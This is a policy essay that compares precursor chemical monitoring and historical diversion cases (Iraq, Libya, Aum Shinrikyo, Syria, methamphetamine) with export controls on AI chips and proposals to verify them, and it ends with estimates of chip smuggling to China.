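# What precursor chemical monitoring teaches about verifying AI chip supply chains

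## How precursor chemicals and AI chips are controlled today

A precursor is a chemical that can be used to make a weapon agent or an illegal drug. Most precursors also go into ordinary products such as medicines, plastics and pesticides, so governments have seldom banned them outright and have instead built systems to track who makes them, who buys them and where they go. An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a data-centre processor built to train or run AI models. It poses a similar problem because the same chip can serve a hospital or a weapons laboratory. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips since 2022, and some researchers now propose international checks on where such chips are and how their owners use them. Chemical controls are a natural place to look for guidance because they have operated for decades across a large private industry. How much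 of that experience applies to chips depends on the purpose of each system and on how chips differ from chemicals.

### Three systems that watch precursors

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires governments that hold them to destroy them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, verifies compliance. The OPCW (2025) reported that 193 countries were bound by the treaty as States Parties at the end of 2024, and that the last declared stockpile was destroyed in July 2023. The treaty also covers civilian industry. It sorts chemicals of concern into three schedules, from those with almost no peaceful use to those used in industry on a large scale. It also covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals above a set quantity, because they could be converted to make weapons. Article VI requires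 every State Party to make annual declarations about the relevant chemicals and facilities, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Inspectors visit a selection of the declared sites. A government that suspects another of cheating may request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory, according to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of five security agreements, notes that the inspected state cannot refuse. Members can suspend the treaty rights of a proven violator, as they did with Syria, but the OPCW has no police or army to make a government comply.

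Drug precursors fall under a separate treaty, the 1988 United Nations convention against drug trafficking. It lists the chemicals in two tables, which held 22 entries in 1992 and have grown since. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a panel of 13 people who serve in a personal capacity, oversees how the treaty is carried out. Its report *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025) lists 191 states and the European Union as parties, which makes membership almost universal. The treaty, as published by the UN's drugs and crime office (UNODC, 1988), requires governments to monitor international trade in the listed chemicals, seize consignments when the evidence points to drug-making, warn one another of suspicious shipments and report their seizures each year. For domestic manufacture and distribution, they need only take "the measures they deem appropriate".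 The Board can ask a government for information and call on it to correct a failing. If the government does not act, the Board can bring the matter to the attention of the other parties and of UN bodies, but it has no right to enter a factory. Much of the daily work is done through an online platform, where exporting countries tell importing countries about shipments before they leave. The United Nations reported more than 34,000 planned shipments on the platform in 2025.

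The Australia Group is an informal group of exporting countries with no founding treaty. Australia convened it in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons in the Iran-Iraq War, according to the Australian foreign minister's *40th Anniversary of the Australia Group* (Wong, 2025). It began with 15 members and now has 42 countries and the European Union, but not China or Russia. Members agree on common lists of chemicals, biological agents and equipment, and each requires licences to export the listed items. The chemical list has grown from 50 precursors in 1991 to over 89, according to *Australia Group (AG)*, a profile by the American non-proliferation organisation NTI. The Australia Group states that participants take on no legally binding obligations, so it cannot compel even its own members. Each government decides for itself whether to grant a licence, as the chair repeated after the June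 2026 plenary (Australia Group, 2026). The group's influence comes from its lists, which many non-members copy into their own law.

### The path of an AI chip

AI chips pass through far fewer hands than chemicals do, at least at the start. Nvidia, the American company that sells most of them, designs its processors but owns no chip factory. AMD, its main American competitor, works the same way, as do Google and Amazon when they design chips for their own data centres. Nvidia's designs go to TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer that makes most of the world's leading AI chips. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands builds.

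The processor also needs very fast memory beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory. Advanced packaging, which TSMC largely performs itself, mounts the processor and the memory stacks together on one base. The maker can then test the finished product and assign it a unique number.

More companies are involved from this stage on. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron fit the chips into servers, often eight to a server and in some newer designs 72 to a rack, and companies such as Dell and Supermicro sell servers under their own names. The largest buyers, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, deal more or less directly with the manufacturers. Smaller buyers go through distributors and resellers, and a server may change hands more than once before it is first used. Servers are installed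 in data centres, some of which are run by neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI chips. Tenants at the end of the chain rent computing time over a network, possibly from another continent, without handling the hardware.

China has a partly separate supply chain, in which Huawei designs AI chips and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them. Controls that work through Nvidia, TSMC or the memory makers can slow this chain by withholding parts and machines, but they do not provide a count of the chips it produces.

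As of December 2026, AI chips and the machines that make them are controlled by national laws, mainly American ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence and for which destinations, under rules that now include one from November 2026. The rules extend to many chips made abroad with American technology, so BIS can control the sale of Taiwanese-made hardware from one foreign country to another. The Netherlands and Japan restrict chipmaking machines under their own laws. The nearest multilateral counterpart is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum in which governments coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology (goods with both civilian and military uses). It decides by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to its lists. No treaty requires a government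 to count the AI chips on its territory, declare them to an international body or admit inspectors to see them. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari drew on a database of 33 arms control treaties to sketch an inspectorate for AI in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), but they had to assume a treaty for it to serve.

### Denial and assurance

Discussions of chip controls often conflate two aims that require different mechanisms. Denial means keeping a good from rivals or criminals who have not agreed to any restrictions. Assurance means giving the parties to an agreement reason to believe that all of them are complying.

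An exporting government enforces denial at the point of sale and at the border, mainly through licences. It is trying to stop smugglers, front companies and buyers who lie about what they want the good for. It can do this without access to the rival's territory, but it needs honest exporters, alert customs officers and, usually, help from the countries the goods pass through.

An assurance system has to work even if a government cheats within its own territory. Such a government controls the customs service, police and company records that a denial system relies on, and it can issue itself any licence. It may also make the controlled good at home, so nothing crosses a border. Partners therefore want declarations they can check against other evidence, and outside inspectors with a right of access.

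The Australia Group is a denial arrangement, while the CWC is mostly an assurance arrangement, although it also restricts some trade with non-members. The drug convention is harder to classify because it tries to deny chemicals to traffickers but assumes that the governments at both ends of a shipment want the same thing, and it gives the Board few means of responding when one of them does not. Every participant in the Australia Group is also a party to the CWC, yet continues to refuse exports to other parties it distrusts. This has led critics to object that the group conflicts with the promise of technical exchange in the Biological Weapons Convention. Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* reports both this objection and the members' reply that the group complements that convention and the CWC.

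American chip controls are a form of denial. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses an example of assurance as a test case, an agreement in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips. An undeclared run above that amount would be a violation. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, does not claim that the two governments are ready to sign. The agreement makes sense only if neither government expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, since a government that was ahead and did expect this would gain by hiding its progress.

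Which chips matter depends on whether the aim is denial or assurance. Under denial, an Nvidia chip that reached China without a licence is a violation, but a Huawei chip made and used in China is not. Under an assurance agreement, China would have to declare both. Denial can make assurance harder, because a government whose companies bought chips in breach of American law has a reason to leave those chips off its declaration.

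### Bulk goods and countable goods

Chemicals are bulk goods. In 2023, OPCW figures show, 124 countries took part in trade in about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals, the schedule with the widest industrial use. One tonne is as good as another, and a tonne poured into a tank cannot be picked out again. An auditor of a chemical plant therefore has to work by material balance:

expected stock = opening stock + production + purchases − consumption − sales

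Every term on the right-hand side carries some measurement error. If a plant handles 50,000 tonnes a year and its meters are accurate to one per cent, its records can be off by 500 tonnes even if nobody has lied. AI chips can be counted individually, so if a data centre should hold 100,000 chips and 500 are missing, an auditor can ask the owner about each missing chip by serial number. This is the best reason to think that some part of chip monitoring could be stricter than chemical monitoring, provided the serial number is bound to the silicon and not just printed on a label.

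AI chips are also easier to monitor at the fabrication stage because so few plants make them. By the end of 2024, governments had declared 5,502 industrial facilities in 80 countries to the OPCW. A comparable list for leading AI chips would include only a handful of fabrication plants, though it would have thousands of entries further down the supply chain.

Other differences also make precursors easier to control than AI chips. Industry uses up a precursor in making something else, so it poses a risk only briefly, and a check at the time of sale covers much of that period. An AI chip works for years, during which its owner can resell it, move it or switch it between permitted and forbidden uses without changing how it looks. A precursor must also be physically present wherever someone makes the weapon or the drug, whereas a user in another country can operate a chip remotely, which border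 checks on shipments don't prevent. A leading AI chip also sells for tens of thousands of dollars and fits in a suitcase, so even a small consignment can be worth the effort of smuggling.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that the analogy's main weakness is that an inspector of AI chips has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, instead of whether a substance is present. They observe that sarin has no civilian use, while a cluster of AI chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. The comparison is a little unfair because sarin is a finished weapon and chips are an input, and precursors can also have both civilian and military uses. But an inspector can settle doubts about a chemical plant by finding nerve agent in a sample, whereas no physical sample from a server would show what it computed last month.

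### Two tests for a dual-use good

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe try to explain why some dual-use technologies end up under agreed limits and others do not. They assess each technology on distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, and integration, which is how deeply the technology is embedded in armed forces and in the civilian economy. They judge distinguishability by physical appearance, by whether the military and civilian versions follow the same path of development, by how owners deploy them, and by how fast a civilian item can become a military one. They score integration separately for the military and civilian realms.

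When a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, verifiers need closer access to detect cheating. Close access reveals more when a technology is widely used, because an inspector checking one weapon also learns about other weapons and trade secrets. A technology with both properties falls into what the two researchers call a "dead zone", where states reject most forms of agreement. They coded 24 technologies, some of them over several periods, and five of those codings matter most here.

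| Technology and period | Military use easy to tell apart? | Military integration | Civilian integration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets, 1970–2020 | Yes | Low | Low | Agreements with a mix of verification measures |
| Nuclear, 1945–2020 | No | Low | Low | Agreement with intrusive inspection |
| Chemical, 1850–2020 | No | Low | High | Agreement with intrusive inspection |
| Biological, 1953–2020 | No | Low | High | Agreement without a verification protocol |
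| Cyber, 1969–2020 | No | High | High | Considered, no agreement |

On this account, the CWC was possible because chemical weapons were only a small part of armed forces. Inspectors could visit chemical plants without learning much about anyone's army. The remaining concern was commercial secrecy, which companies protected by pressing for limits on the inspections. Yet biological technology has the same scores, and Vaynman and Volpe place it in the dead zone and chemical technology outside it, so the two tests alone do not explain the difference. Daley points to ordinary politics in the failed talks on biological verification, including quarrels over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. A good can therefore be closely integrated into civilian industry and still be open to inspection if its makers accept the terms.

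Military and civilian uses are harder to tell apart for AI chips than for precursors. The same model of chip goes into military and civilian servers, the data centres look alike, and conversion takes only as long as loading different software. AI chips are also deeply integrated into the civilian economy, and more integrated into military work than poison gas ever was, since one cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and weapons programmes. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to land in the dead zone and suggest that governments regulate conduct instead of capability. However, their forecast is about AI systems and algorithms, and their data exclude components such as microprocessors, so applying it to chips is a plausible extrapolation. The forecast also matters less for denial than for assurance. Vaynman and Volpe count both multilateral export controls and disarmament treaties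 as agreements, but export controls carry less risk of exposure because an exporter who refuses a sale reveals none of its own secrets to the buyer.

Their history of rockets shows that a technology's scores can change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and the Soviets would not accept inspections of both. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space launchers had grown larger and still used well-known pads. American negotiators dropped the demand for inspections, and the two countries then agreed to limit missiles.

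Chip verifiers may be able to do something comparable if they check how much computing power sits in one place instead of whether its use is military. Daley argues that a large training cluster is an industrial installation with heavy demands for power and cooling, so it offers more to observe than a biology laboratory does. This makes detection easier, but monitoring could still expose sensitive information. To confirm that a training run stayed under a limit, a monitor might want chip inventories, network layouts and records of use, from which a rival could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do secret work. Daley proposes designing monitoring so that proof of compliance can be separated from all other information, a property he calls filterability. Researchers have measured and reduced such leakage in six bounded verification tasks. Daley acknowledges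 that it is still conjecture whether anyone can do this across a whole regime, against a hostile state.

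## How precursor chemicals have been diverted

Diversion is the movement of a lawfully made or sold good to a forbidden user or use. The best evidence on how weapons programmes have obtained chemicals this way comes from UN inspectors in Iraq, from criminal courts and from parliamentary inquiries in Europe. This evidence covers only a few programmes, most of them from the 1980s. The record on drug precursors is much larger because traffickers constantly need fresh supplies, and economists have used it to measure what happens when a government cuts the supply.

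### Iraq before and after export controls

Iraq set up a large chemical weapons programme in 1981, soon after its war with Iran began. It could not yet make the precursors itself and bought about 95 per cent of them abroad, according to *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005), a report by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that inspected Iraq until 2003. Between the mid-1970s and 1990, more than 200 foreign suppliers, only some of whom knew what the goods were for, provided major items for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. The chemical programme bought its supplies under the name State Establishment for Pesticide Production. This cover was convincing because pesticide factories of the period needed similar equipment and raw materials, and Iraqi farms did need pesticides, according to UNMOVIC's *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq*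 (2006).

At first, Iraq had few checks to evade. In 1983 the Belgian subsidiary of Phillips Petroleum, an American oil company, supplied Iraq with 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol through a Dutch firm. Thiodiglycol is a mustard gas precursor that is also used in inks and textile dyes. The paperwork named Iraq as the destination. *Chemical Weapons Proliferation* (Zanders, 1990) reports that Belgium had no export controls on chemicals at the time. The Belgian parliamentary committee that later questioned the company did not dispute that the sale had looked legitimate. Phillips stopped its deliveries in 1984, after learning that Iraq was using mustard gas.

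The size of the order might still have prompted a question. A Phillips vice-president told the committee that farm-chemical makers often ordered between 500 and 3,000 tonnes of sulphur compounds. The head of pesticide research at a US Department of Agriculture centre doubted that farming used thiodiglycol at all, and thought other buyers bought a few tens of tonnes at a time. No Belgian office was responsible for deciding which of them was right. A regional authority had licensed the factory on environmental grounds, while national ministries handled exports. The confusion continued after Belgium put thiodiglycol on its export control list in June 1984. When a member of the European Parliament later asked about "TDG", the economics minister answered that the letters stood for tertiary diglycol, which was not on the list and needed no licence.

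Governments began to license precursor exports in 1984, after a UN mission confirmed that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran-Iraq war. The Australia Group began coordinating these controls a year later. Iraq has acknowledged that the controls caused shortages of precursors and equipment. It responded by moving its orders to countries that had no controls or did not apply them, and by buying more than it needed whenever it could. *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, by UNMOVIC, adds that Iraq tried to buy some supplier companies outright.

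Where controls did apply, Iraq bought precursors through brokers with offices in third countries. A broker there could produce an end-use certificate, a signed statement that names the user of a good and its purpose and promises that the user will not pass it on. To the exporting government, the buyer then appeared to be an acceptable customer in an acceptable country. Several freight companies in turn might handle the goods before they reached one of Iraq's neighbours, and an Iraqi shipping company took them over the border. Iraq obtained more than 1,000 tonnes of precursors this way, including several hundred tonnes on a single false certificate.

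### The supplier who stayed

The Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat bought thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan and sold it to Iraq through companies in several countries. *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (European Court of Human Rights, 2010) reproduces the Hague Court of Appeal's findings that he delivered at least 1,116 tonnes in twenty shipments between 1985 and early 1988, at least 38 per cent of all the thiodiglycol Iraq received from 1980 to 1988. All the other suppliers had stopped by the end of 1984, so from 1985 the Iraqi mustard gas programme depended on him alone.

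By these figures, international pressure and the new licensing rules had, within about a year, driven off every seller of an essential chemical except van Anraat, a considerable success for measures that no treaty required. But one determined seller could meet the whole demand, and the court held that his deliveries made possible the mustard gas attacks of 1987 and 1988. The Dutch courts acquitted van Anraat of complicity in genocide and convicted him of complicity in war crimes. The International Crimes Database's *Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat. v. The Netherlands* gives the final sentence as sixteen and a half years. The trial opened in 2005, seventeen years after the last shipment, so the prosecution could punish him and perhaps deter others, but it could not stop the shipments.

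Some of the thiodiglycol came from Alcolac, a manufacturer in Baltimore. JTA, a news agency, reported that American authorities charged van Anraat and an official of a Brooklyn trading company with illegally exporting Alcolac's thiodiglycol on papers that listed Jordan as the destination. The authorities believed it was going to Iraq.

Alcolac's product also reached Iran, the other side in the war, but customs officers intercepted one shipment. The *Los Angeles Times*' *Iran Got Water, Not Nerve Gas Ingredient* reports that in April 1988 officers in Baltimore, who were watching for any export by the company, found 120 tons of thiodiglycol on its way to Singapore. They could have seized the cargo because Alcolac had only a general licence, good for Canada and western Europe, and needed a special one for Singapore. However, the head of the customs office considered this a technical violation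 and thought Alcolac might well have obtained the special licence if it had asked.

The agents therefore let the cargo go to Norfolk, Virginia, where they emptied the drums at night, refilled them with water, and then followed the ship. The buyer named in the papers was only an office in Singapore. The drums went on to Karachi, sat on the docks for 24 days, and left on an Iranian vessel bound for Bandar Abbas. A representative of a West German company later admitted arranging three shipments, totaling 210 tons, for an Iranian diplomat. Alcolac agreed to plead guilty to one export violation.

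Even with a proper licence, the sale to Singapore would have ended in Iran, because the licence would have covered only the stated destination. Customs learned the real destination by tracking a single consignment for ten weeks, using satellite surveillance and informants in Pakistan. Earlier, in 1984, American diplomats had told customs that Alcolac was sending thiodiglycol through Jordan to the Persian Gulf. The company denied knowing of any such sale, and customs dropped the matter because it could not prove otherwise.

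### A real factory as cover

Libya's plant at Rabta, south of Tripoli, depended on foreign equipment and engineering as well as chemicals. The West German company Imhausen-Chemie organised much of the work. It named two projects Pharma 150, one at Rabta and one in Hong Kong, and Zanders reports that it built a factory in Hong Kong as cover. Other firms could then supply parts for what looked like a medicine plant in a British colony. Salzgitter, a state-owned West German engineering company, said it had delivered pipes and electrical equipment on an order for Hong Kong, but it later emerged that it had held meetings with Imhausen about the construction in Libya.

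Some of the cargo went through Antwerp. Belgium required licences to export listed chemicals but none to move them through its territory, and its customs service accepted "Destination sea" on transit papers. Officers physically checked no more than 2 per cent of shipments. According to Zanders, a trading company called Cross Link is believed to have sent building materials and chemicals from Antwerp to Tripoli in 1986 on a ship whose declared destination was Hong Kong. Police arrested two Belgians over the shipments, but prosecutors could pursue them only for fraud and forgery because breaking an embargo was not in itself a crime in Belgium.

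West Germany had stricter laws but too few people to apply them. Its licensing office had a staff of about 80 for some 80,000 applications a year, or roughly four per person each working day, and few had technical training. The government did have warnings, and it gave parliament a report on what it had known (Bundesregierung 1989). *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex* (Helms 1989) gives a condensed chronology in the US Senate record. The West German intelligence service filed 24 reports of Libyan chemical weapons activity between April 1980 and January 1989. In July 1984 the embassy in Moscow passed on a tip that named Imhausen and described the Hong Kong cover. Officials first briefed Chancellor Helmut Kohl in October 1988.

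Helms, an American senator and a severe critic of Bonn, concluded that officials knew their superiors did not want to hear accusations against exporters. Zanders suggests that doubts about an earlier accusation may also have made the government slow to act. For more than five years the same intelligence service had believed that Libya was making chemical weapons with German equipment at a different site, Abu Kammash, and it formally withdrew that assessment in October 1988. The two explanations are compatible, and both reflect poorly on a system in which one office held the tip and another held the licence files. The *Los Angeles Times*' *W. Germans Confirm They Helped Libya* reported that as late as January 1989 the finance authorities had cleared Imhausen in a first inquiry, about a week before the government obtained evidence against German firms.

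A court in Mannheim sent Imhausen's owner to prison for five years in 1990. Libya had always maintained that Rabta produced medicines, but it admitted making mustard gas there when it joined the CWC in 2004. Belgium closed the transit gap in December 1989 by requiring licences for nine listed chemicals, and West Germany extended its lists and penalties. *Verhalten der Sicherheitsbehörden zum Export deutscher Komponenten für eine Giftgasanlage nach Libyen* (1996), a German government reply to parliament, concerns an allegation that three Germans used the same method again, buying industrial control systems through a web of companies between 1990 and 1993 and delivering them to Libya for a second suspected plant, at Tarhuna.

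### Purchases inside one country

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, bought the materials for the nerve agent sarin in Japan through companies it controlled, so wholesalers were selling to registered Japanese businesses. The group released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Because the purchases were domestic, nobody asked for an export licence or an end-use certificate, and the CWC was not yet in force.

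According to a history on the website of the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan (FCCJ), police in Nagano prefecture traced the raw materials for sarin to one of Aum's front companies within a month of the Matsumoto attack. The subway attack came about eight months later. On 1 January 1995, the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* had also reported sarin residue in the soil near an Aum building. Sales records had given investigators the right name in time, but the authorities failed to use it to prevent the subway attack.

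### Syria and a common solvent

Governments approved the best-documented European sales of precursor chemicals to Syria before 2013. In September 2013 the German government told parliament that it had licensed about 137 tonnes of dual-use chemicals for Syria between 2002 and 2006, and that it had no sign they were used for anything but the civilian purposes the buyers had stated. Britain licensed two chemicals for a Syrian company in January 2012 and revoked the licences that summer under new European Union sanctions, before anything had shipped. Neither episode is a proven diversion, but both show that officials were willing to accept a buyer's stated purposes even though Syria had stayed out of the CWC and Western governments suspected it of holding chemical weapons. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, but its declaration proved incomplete. The German government later told parliament that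 it had a strong interest in establishing whether German companies had unlawfully exported goods that Syria or Iraq used to make chemical weapons (Bundesregierung, 2015).

Three Belgian companies sent 96 tonnes of isopropanol, a sarin precursor, to Syria between 2014 and 2016 without the required export licence. Isopropanol is also a solvent found in paint remover and cleaning fluid, and it is not on the CWC's schedules. But EU sanctions had required a licence since September 2013 to send it to Syria at a concentration of 95 per cent or more, as Bellingcat's *Belgium Illegally Shipped 96 Tonnes of Sarin Precursor to Syria* (2018) explains. Some reports of the case mention 168 tonnes, which The New Arab, citing the Belgian magazine *Knack*, gives as the total for Syria and Lebanon together.

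A spokeswoman for the Belgian finance ministry said the companies had left isopropanol off their shipping documents. The companies replied that they had not known about the licence rule and that customs officials had known about the exports, according to RNZ (2018). In February 2019 a criminal court in Antwerp convicted the companies of breaching the sanctions, but the conviction did not establish that any of the solvent went into a weapon. Duane Morris' *Belgium* (2019), a law firm's note on the verdict, lists fines of €346,443, €500,000 and €75,000, of which the court suspended all but €200,000 in total.

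Reporters found the case partly through UN Comtrade, a public database of trade figures that governments submit, although Belgian customs had already taken it to court by then. Customs services do not seem to have searched such data systematically. In 2019 three campaign groups filed criminal complaints alleging that three other European companies were involved in a separate 2014 shipment of chemicals to Syria. TRIAL International's *German and Belgian prosecutors urged to shed light on exports* (2019) says that when the groups first wrote to the Belgian and German customs authorities, both said they were unaware of the exports.

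### Drug precursors: a moving supply

A weapons programme may need only a few large deliveries, but drug traffickers need deliveries for as long as they have customers, so they respond to each new control while officials are still applying it. This happened with methamphetamine in the United States. Large producers at first obtained their main precursors, the cold medicine ingredients ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, in bulk from international trade. According to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, which summarises an investigation by the Portland *Oregonian*, only nine factories in the world made the two substances. With so few sources, American officials could press exporters and importers directly, and by 1995 they had blocked much of the trade. A later system of advance notice between exporting and importing governments extended this pressure to other countries.

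Smaller producers could still buy the medicines in shops. Congress responded with a law, signed in March 2006, that moved pseudoephedrine behind the pharmacy counter, required buyers to show identification and limited each buyer to nine grams a month (*Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience*). A limit per person does not by itself stop a group from buying for one producer. At least a dozen states went further and made pharmacies record their customers' details, and Oregon and Mississippi required a prescription.

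Production then moved abroad. *Narcotics Anonymous members in recovery from methamphetamine use disorder* describes how large quantities of the finished drug arrived from Mexico after the United States restricted retail sales. When Mexico also restricted ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, producers there switched to a different starting material that they could make from less closely controlled chemicals. American customs and pharmacies could do little about either change, because the precursor no longer entered the country.

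### Which routes recur

The cases fall into six routes, though most real diversions combined two or three.

| Route | Main cases | Check that failed | What interrupted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front company | Iraq's pesticide establishment; Imhausen's Hong Kong project; Aum's companies | Sellers and officials accepted a registered business with a plausible need | War and UN inspection in Iraq; exposure of Rabta; police action against Aum after the Tokyo attack |
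| False end user | Iraq's brokers | Exporting governments relied on certificates from third countries | No recorded licence check; the loss of willing suppliers made it slower and dearer |
| Transshipment | Alcolac's sales through Singapore and Karachi; Rabta cargo through Antwerp | Licences covered the declared destination; Belgium did not license transit | Physical tracking of one shipment; later, Belgian transit licences |
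| Complicit supplier | Van Anraat; Imhausen | Enforcement depended on the seller's honesty | Publicity and arrests, years after the sales began |
| Purchase below the threshold | Cold medicines in the United States | Each sale was lawful | Identity checks and prescriptions, followed by imports of the finished drug |
| Home production from earlier-stage materials | Iraq after 1988; Mexican drug producers | Trade controls did not reach domestic production | The 1991 Gulf War in Iraq; no lasting interruption in Mexico |

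Front companies and transshipment recur most often. A licensing officer is bound to ask who the buyer is and where the goods are going, and a dishonest buyer can use these two methods to give false answers for the cost of an office and some extra freight. The Belgian isopropanol sale does not fit any of the six routes well. The exporters sent a common product to a restricted country without the required licence, which was an ordinary compliance failure.

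Domestic production limits trade controls more than any other route. After 1988 Iraq started several projects to make its own critical precursors, using its own oil, phosphate rock and sulphur. The Gulf War interrupted the work, and UNMOVIC later concluded that monitors would have to cover part of Iraq's petrochemical and mining industries as well as its imports. Export controls had helped to create this problem, because Iraq had less reason to build such plants while it could buy what it needed from Europe. This is a reason to add inspections to export controls, but it does not mean the controls were a mistake, because the replacement plants would have taken years to build and would have been large enough to find.

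Officials stopped almost none of these diversions by reading a certificate and refusing a licence. That impression is partly due to gaps in the record, because successful refusals rarely become public. A buyer who gives up after a refusal leaves no smuggled cargo for a court to examine. Zanders describes one refusal that did become public, although the Dutch government had insisted on confidentiality. The United States persuaded the Dutch to stop a company from building a suspect pesticide plant in Iran. Swiss and Italian firms that Iran approached afterwards also withdrew under American pressure.

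The record also omits undiscovered diversions, and there is no sound way to estimate how many there were. It is most complete for Iraq, where, after a military defeat, inspectors could search ministries and bank branches and question everyone from managers to truck drivers. Even there, UNMOVIC deliberately left the names of supplier countries, companies and individuals out of its published account. The United Nations (1999) reported that inspectors were still waiting for several governments to answer questions about Iraq's foreign purchases, and UNMOVIC later wrote that some had been unwilling to disclose what they had supplied. A table of known cases therefore shows which routes are possible but is a poor guide to how common each one is.

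A lack of evidence is more informative after a thorough search. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that looked for weapons after the 2003 invasion, had access to Iraqi sites, papers and officials. It found that Iraq had an effective network for buying forbidden goods while under UN sanctions, but it found no evidence that Iraq had used the network to buy precursors in bulk.

Each purchase Iraq made abroad left copies of orders, letters of credit, shipping papers and customs forms in several countries, and Iraq could destroy only its own copies. UN inspectors used suppliers' records to identify dozens of pieces of chemical equipment that Iraq had not declared. These records were most useful afterwards, to investigators who were already looking for a programme.

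### What cutting the supply achieves

Methamphetamine offers the best measurements of a supply cut. In May 1995 the American authorities shut down two suppliers that may have been providing more than half of the precursors used by the country's producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared prices, purity, hospital and treatment admissions, drug tests of people under arrest, and crime before and after the closures, mainly with data from California. The effects were very large:

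| Measure | Change after the closures |
|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled |
| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 per cent |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Down 50 per cent |
| Treatment admissions | Down 35 per cent |
| Use among people under arrest | Down 55 per cent |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Down 50 per cent |

There was no sign of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. Several separately collected measures changed sharply at the same time, so coincidence is unlikely to explain the changes.

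The price returned to its earlier level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly returned to theirs within eighteen. The closures caused a large disruption because supply had been concentrated in two firms. It was brief because demand remained, the tripled price gave other sellers a strong incentive to replace those firms, and nothing prevented them from entering the business. Producers could also switch from ephedrine to pseudoephedrine tablets, which American law then treated more leniently.

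Later rules had more uneven results. James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu compared hospital admissions in western states before and after federal precursor rules introduced between 1989 and 1997. They found that admissions fell after rules aimed at the bulk products large producers used, but a rule aimed at the products small producers used had little effect. Other indicators fit this pattern less well, so the 1997 rule may have had only a modest effect, and something else may have contributed to the fall after 1989. In later work, Cunningham and colleagues linked Mexico's restrictions to the appearance of less potent methamphetamine in the United States, as expected if producers had been forced to change their starting materials.

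The retail limits are easier to evaluate because states introduced them at different times, which lets researchers compare states with and without them. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) estimated that the state laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent, but found no evidence of a change in consumption. Fewer home laboratories meant fewer fires and poisonings, but users evidently obtained the drug elsewhere. Nationally, methamphetamine use declined for a few years after the restrictions and then rose by 195 per cent between 2010 and 2018, according to *Oxytocin, a Novel Treatment for Methamphetamine Use Disorder*, a review of possible treatments.

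None of these studies can show how a supply cut would affect a government, because they measure a market in which thousands of users react to price. A state weapons programme is a single buyer that hardly needs to consider price. Alcolac's 120 tons of thiodiglycol had a declared value of $198,860, so if the price had tripled, Iran would have paid about $400,000 more, a trivial sum for a country at war. A government can also stockpile a chemical before a control takes effect, as Iraq tried to do, and can order its own industry to make a substitute even at a loss.

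Delays may also matter more for weapons than for drugs. Drug users who go without for a year may return to the market afterwards, so a temporary interruption has little lasting effect. But a government that wants a weapon for a particular war may not get it in time if it is delayed by eighteen months. Iraq's experience offers only limited evidence that delays work this way. Its officials acknowledged shortages, and it failed to import the fermentation equipment it wanted for a dedicated biological weapons plant. However, most of its chemical weapons production took place while export controls were in force. It had produced only hundreds of tonnes of chemical agent by the end of 1984, when export licensing was just beginning, and by its own declaration the total had reached about 3,850 tonnes by 1991.

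## How AI chips have been diverted

Investigators reconstructed most of the chemical cases years after the goods had moved, but the diversion of AI chips to China is still going on. Much of the evidence comes from press investigations, Chinese purchasing records and indictments that have not been tested in court. Still, the evidence covers every stage of the trade, from the first sale to the laboratory that ends up with the chip, and researchers have used it to estimate how many chips have reached China.

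### Estimates of the total

In 2023, a year after the first broad US controls, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would get hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or possibly a few thousand (CNAS, 2023). In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper from CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025).

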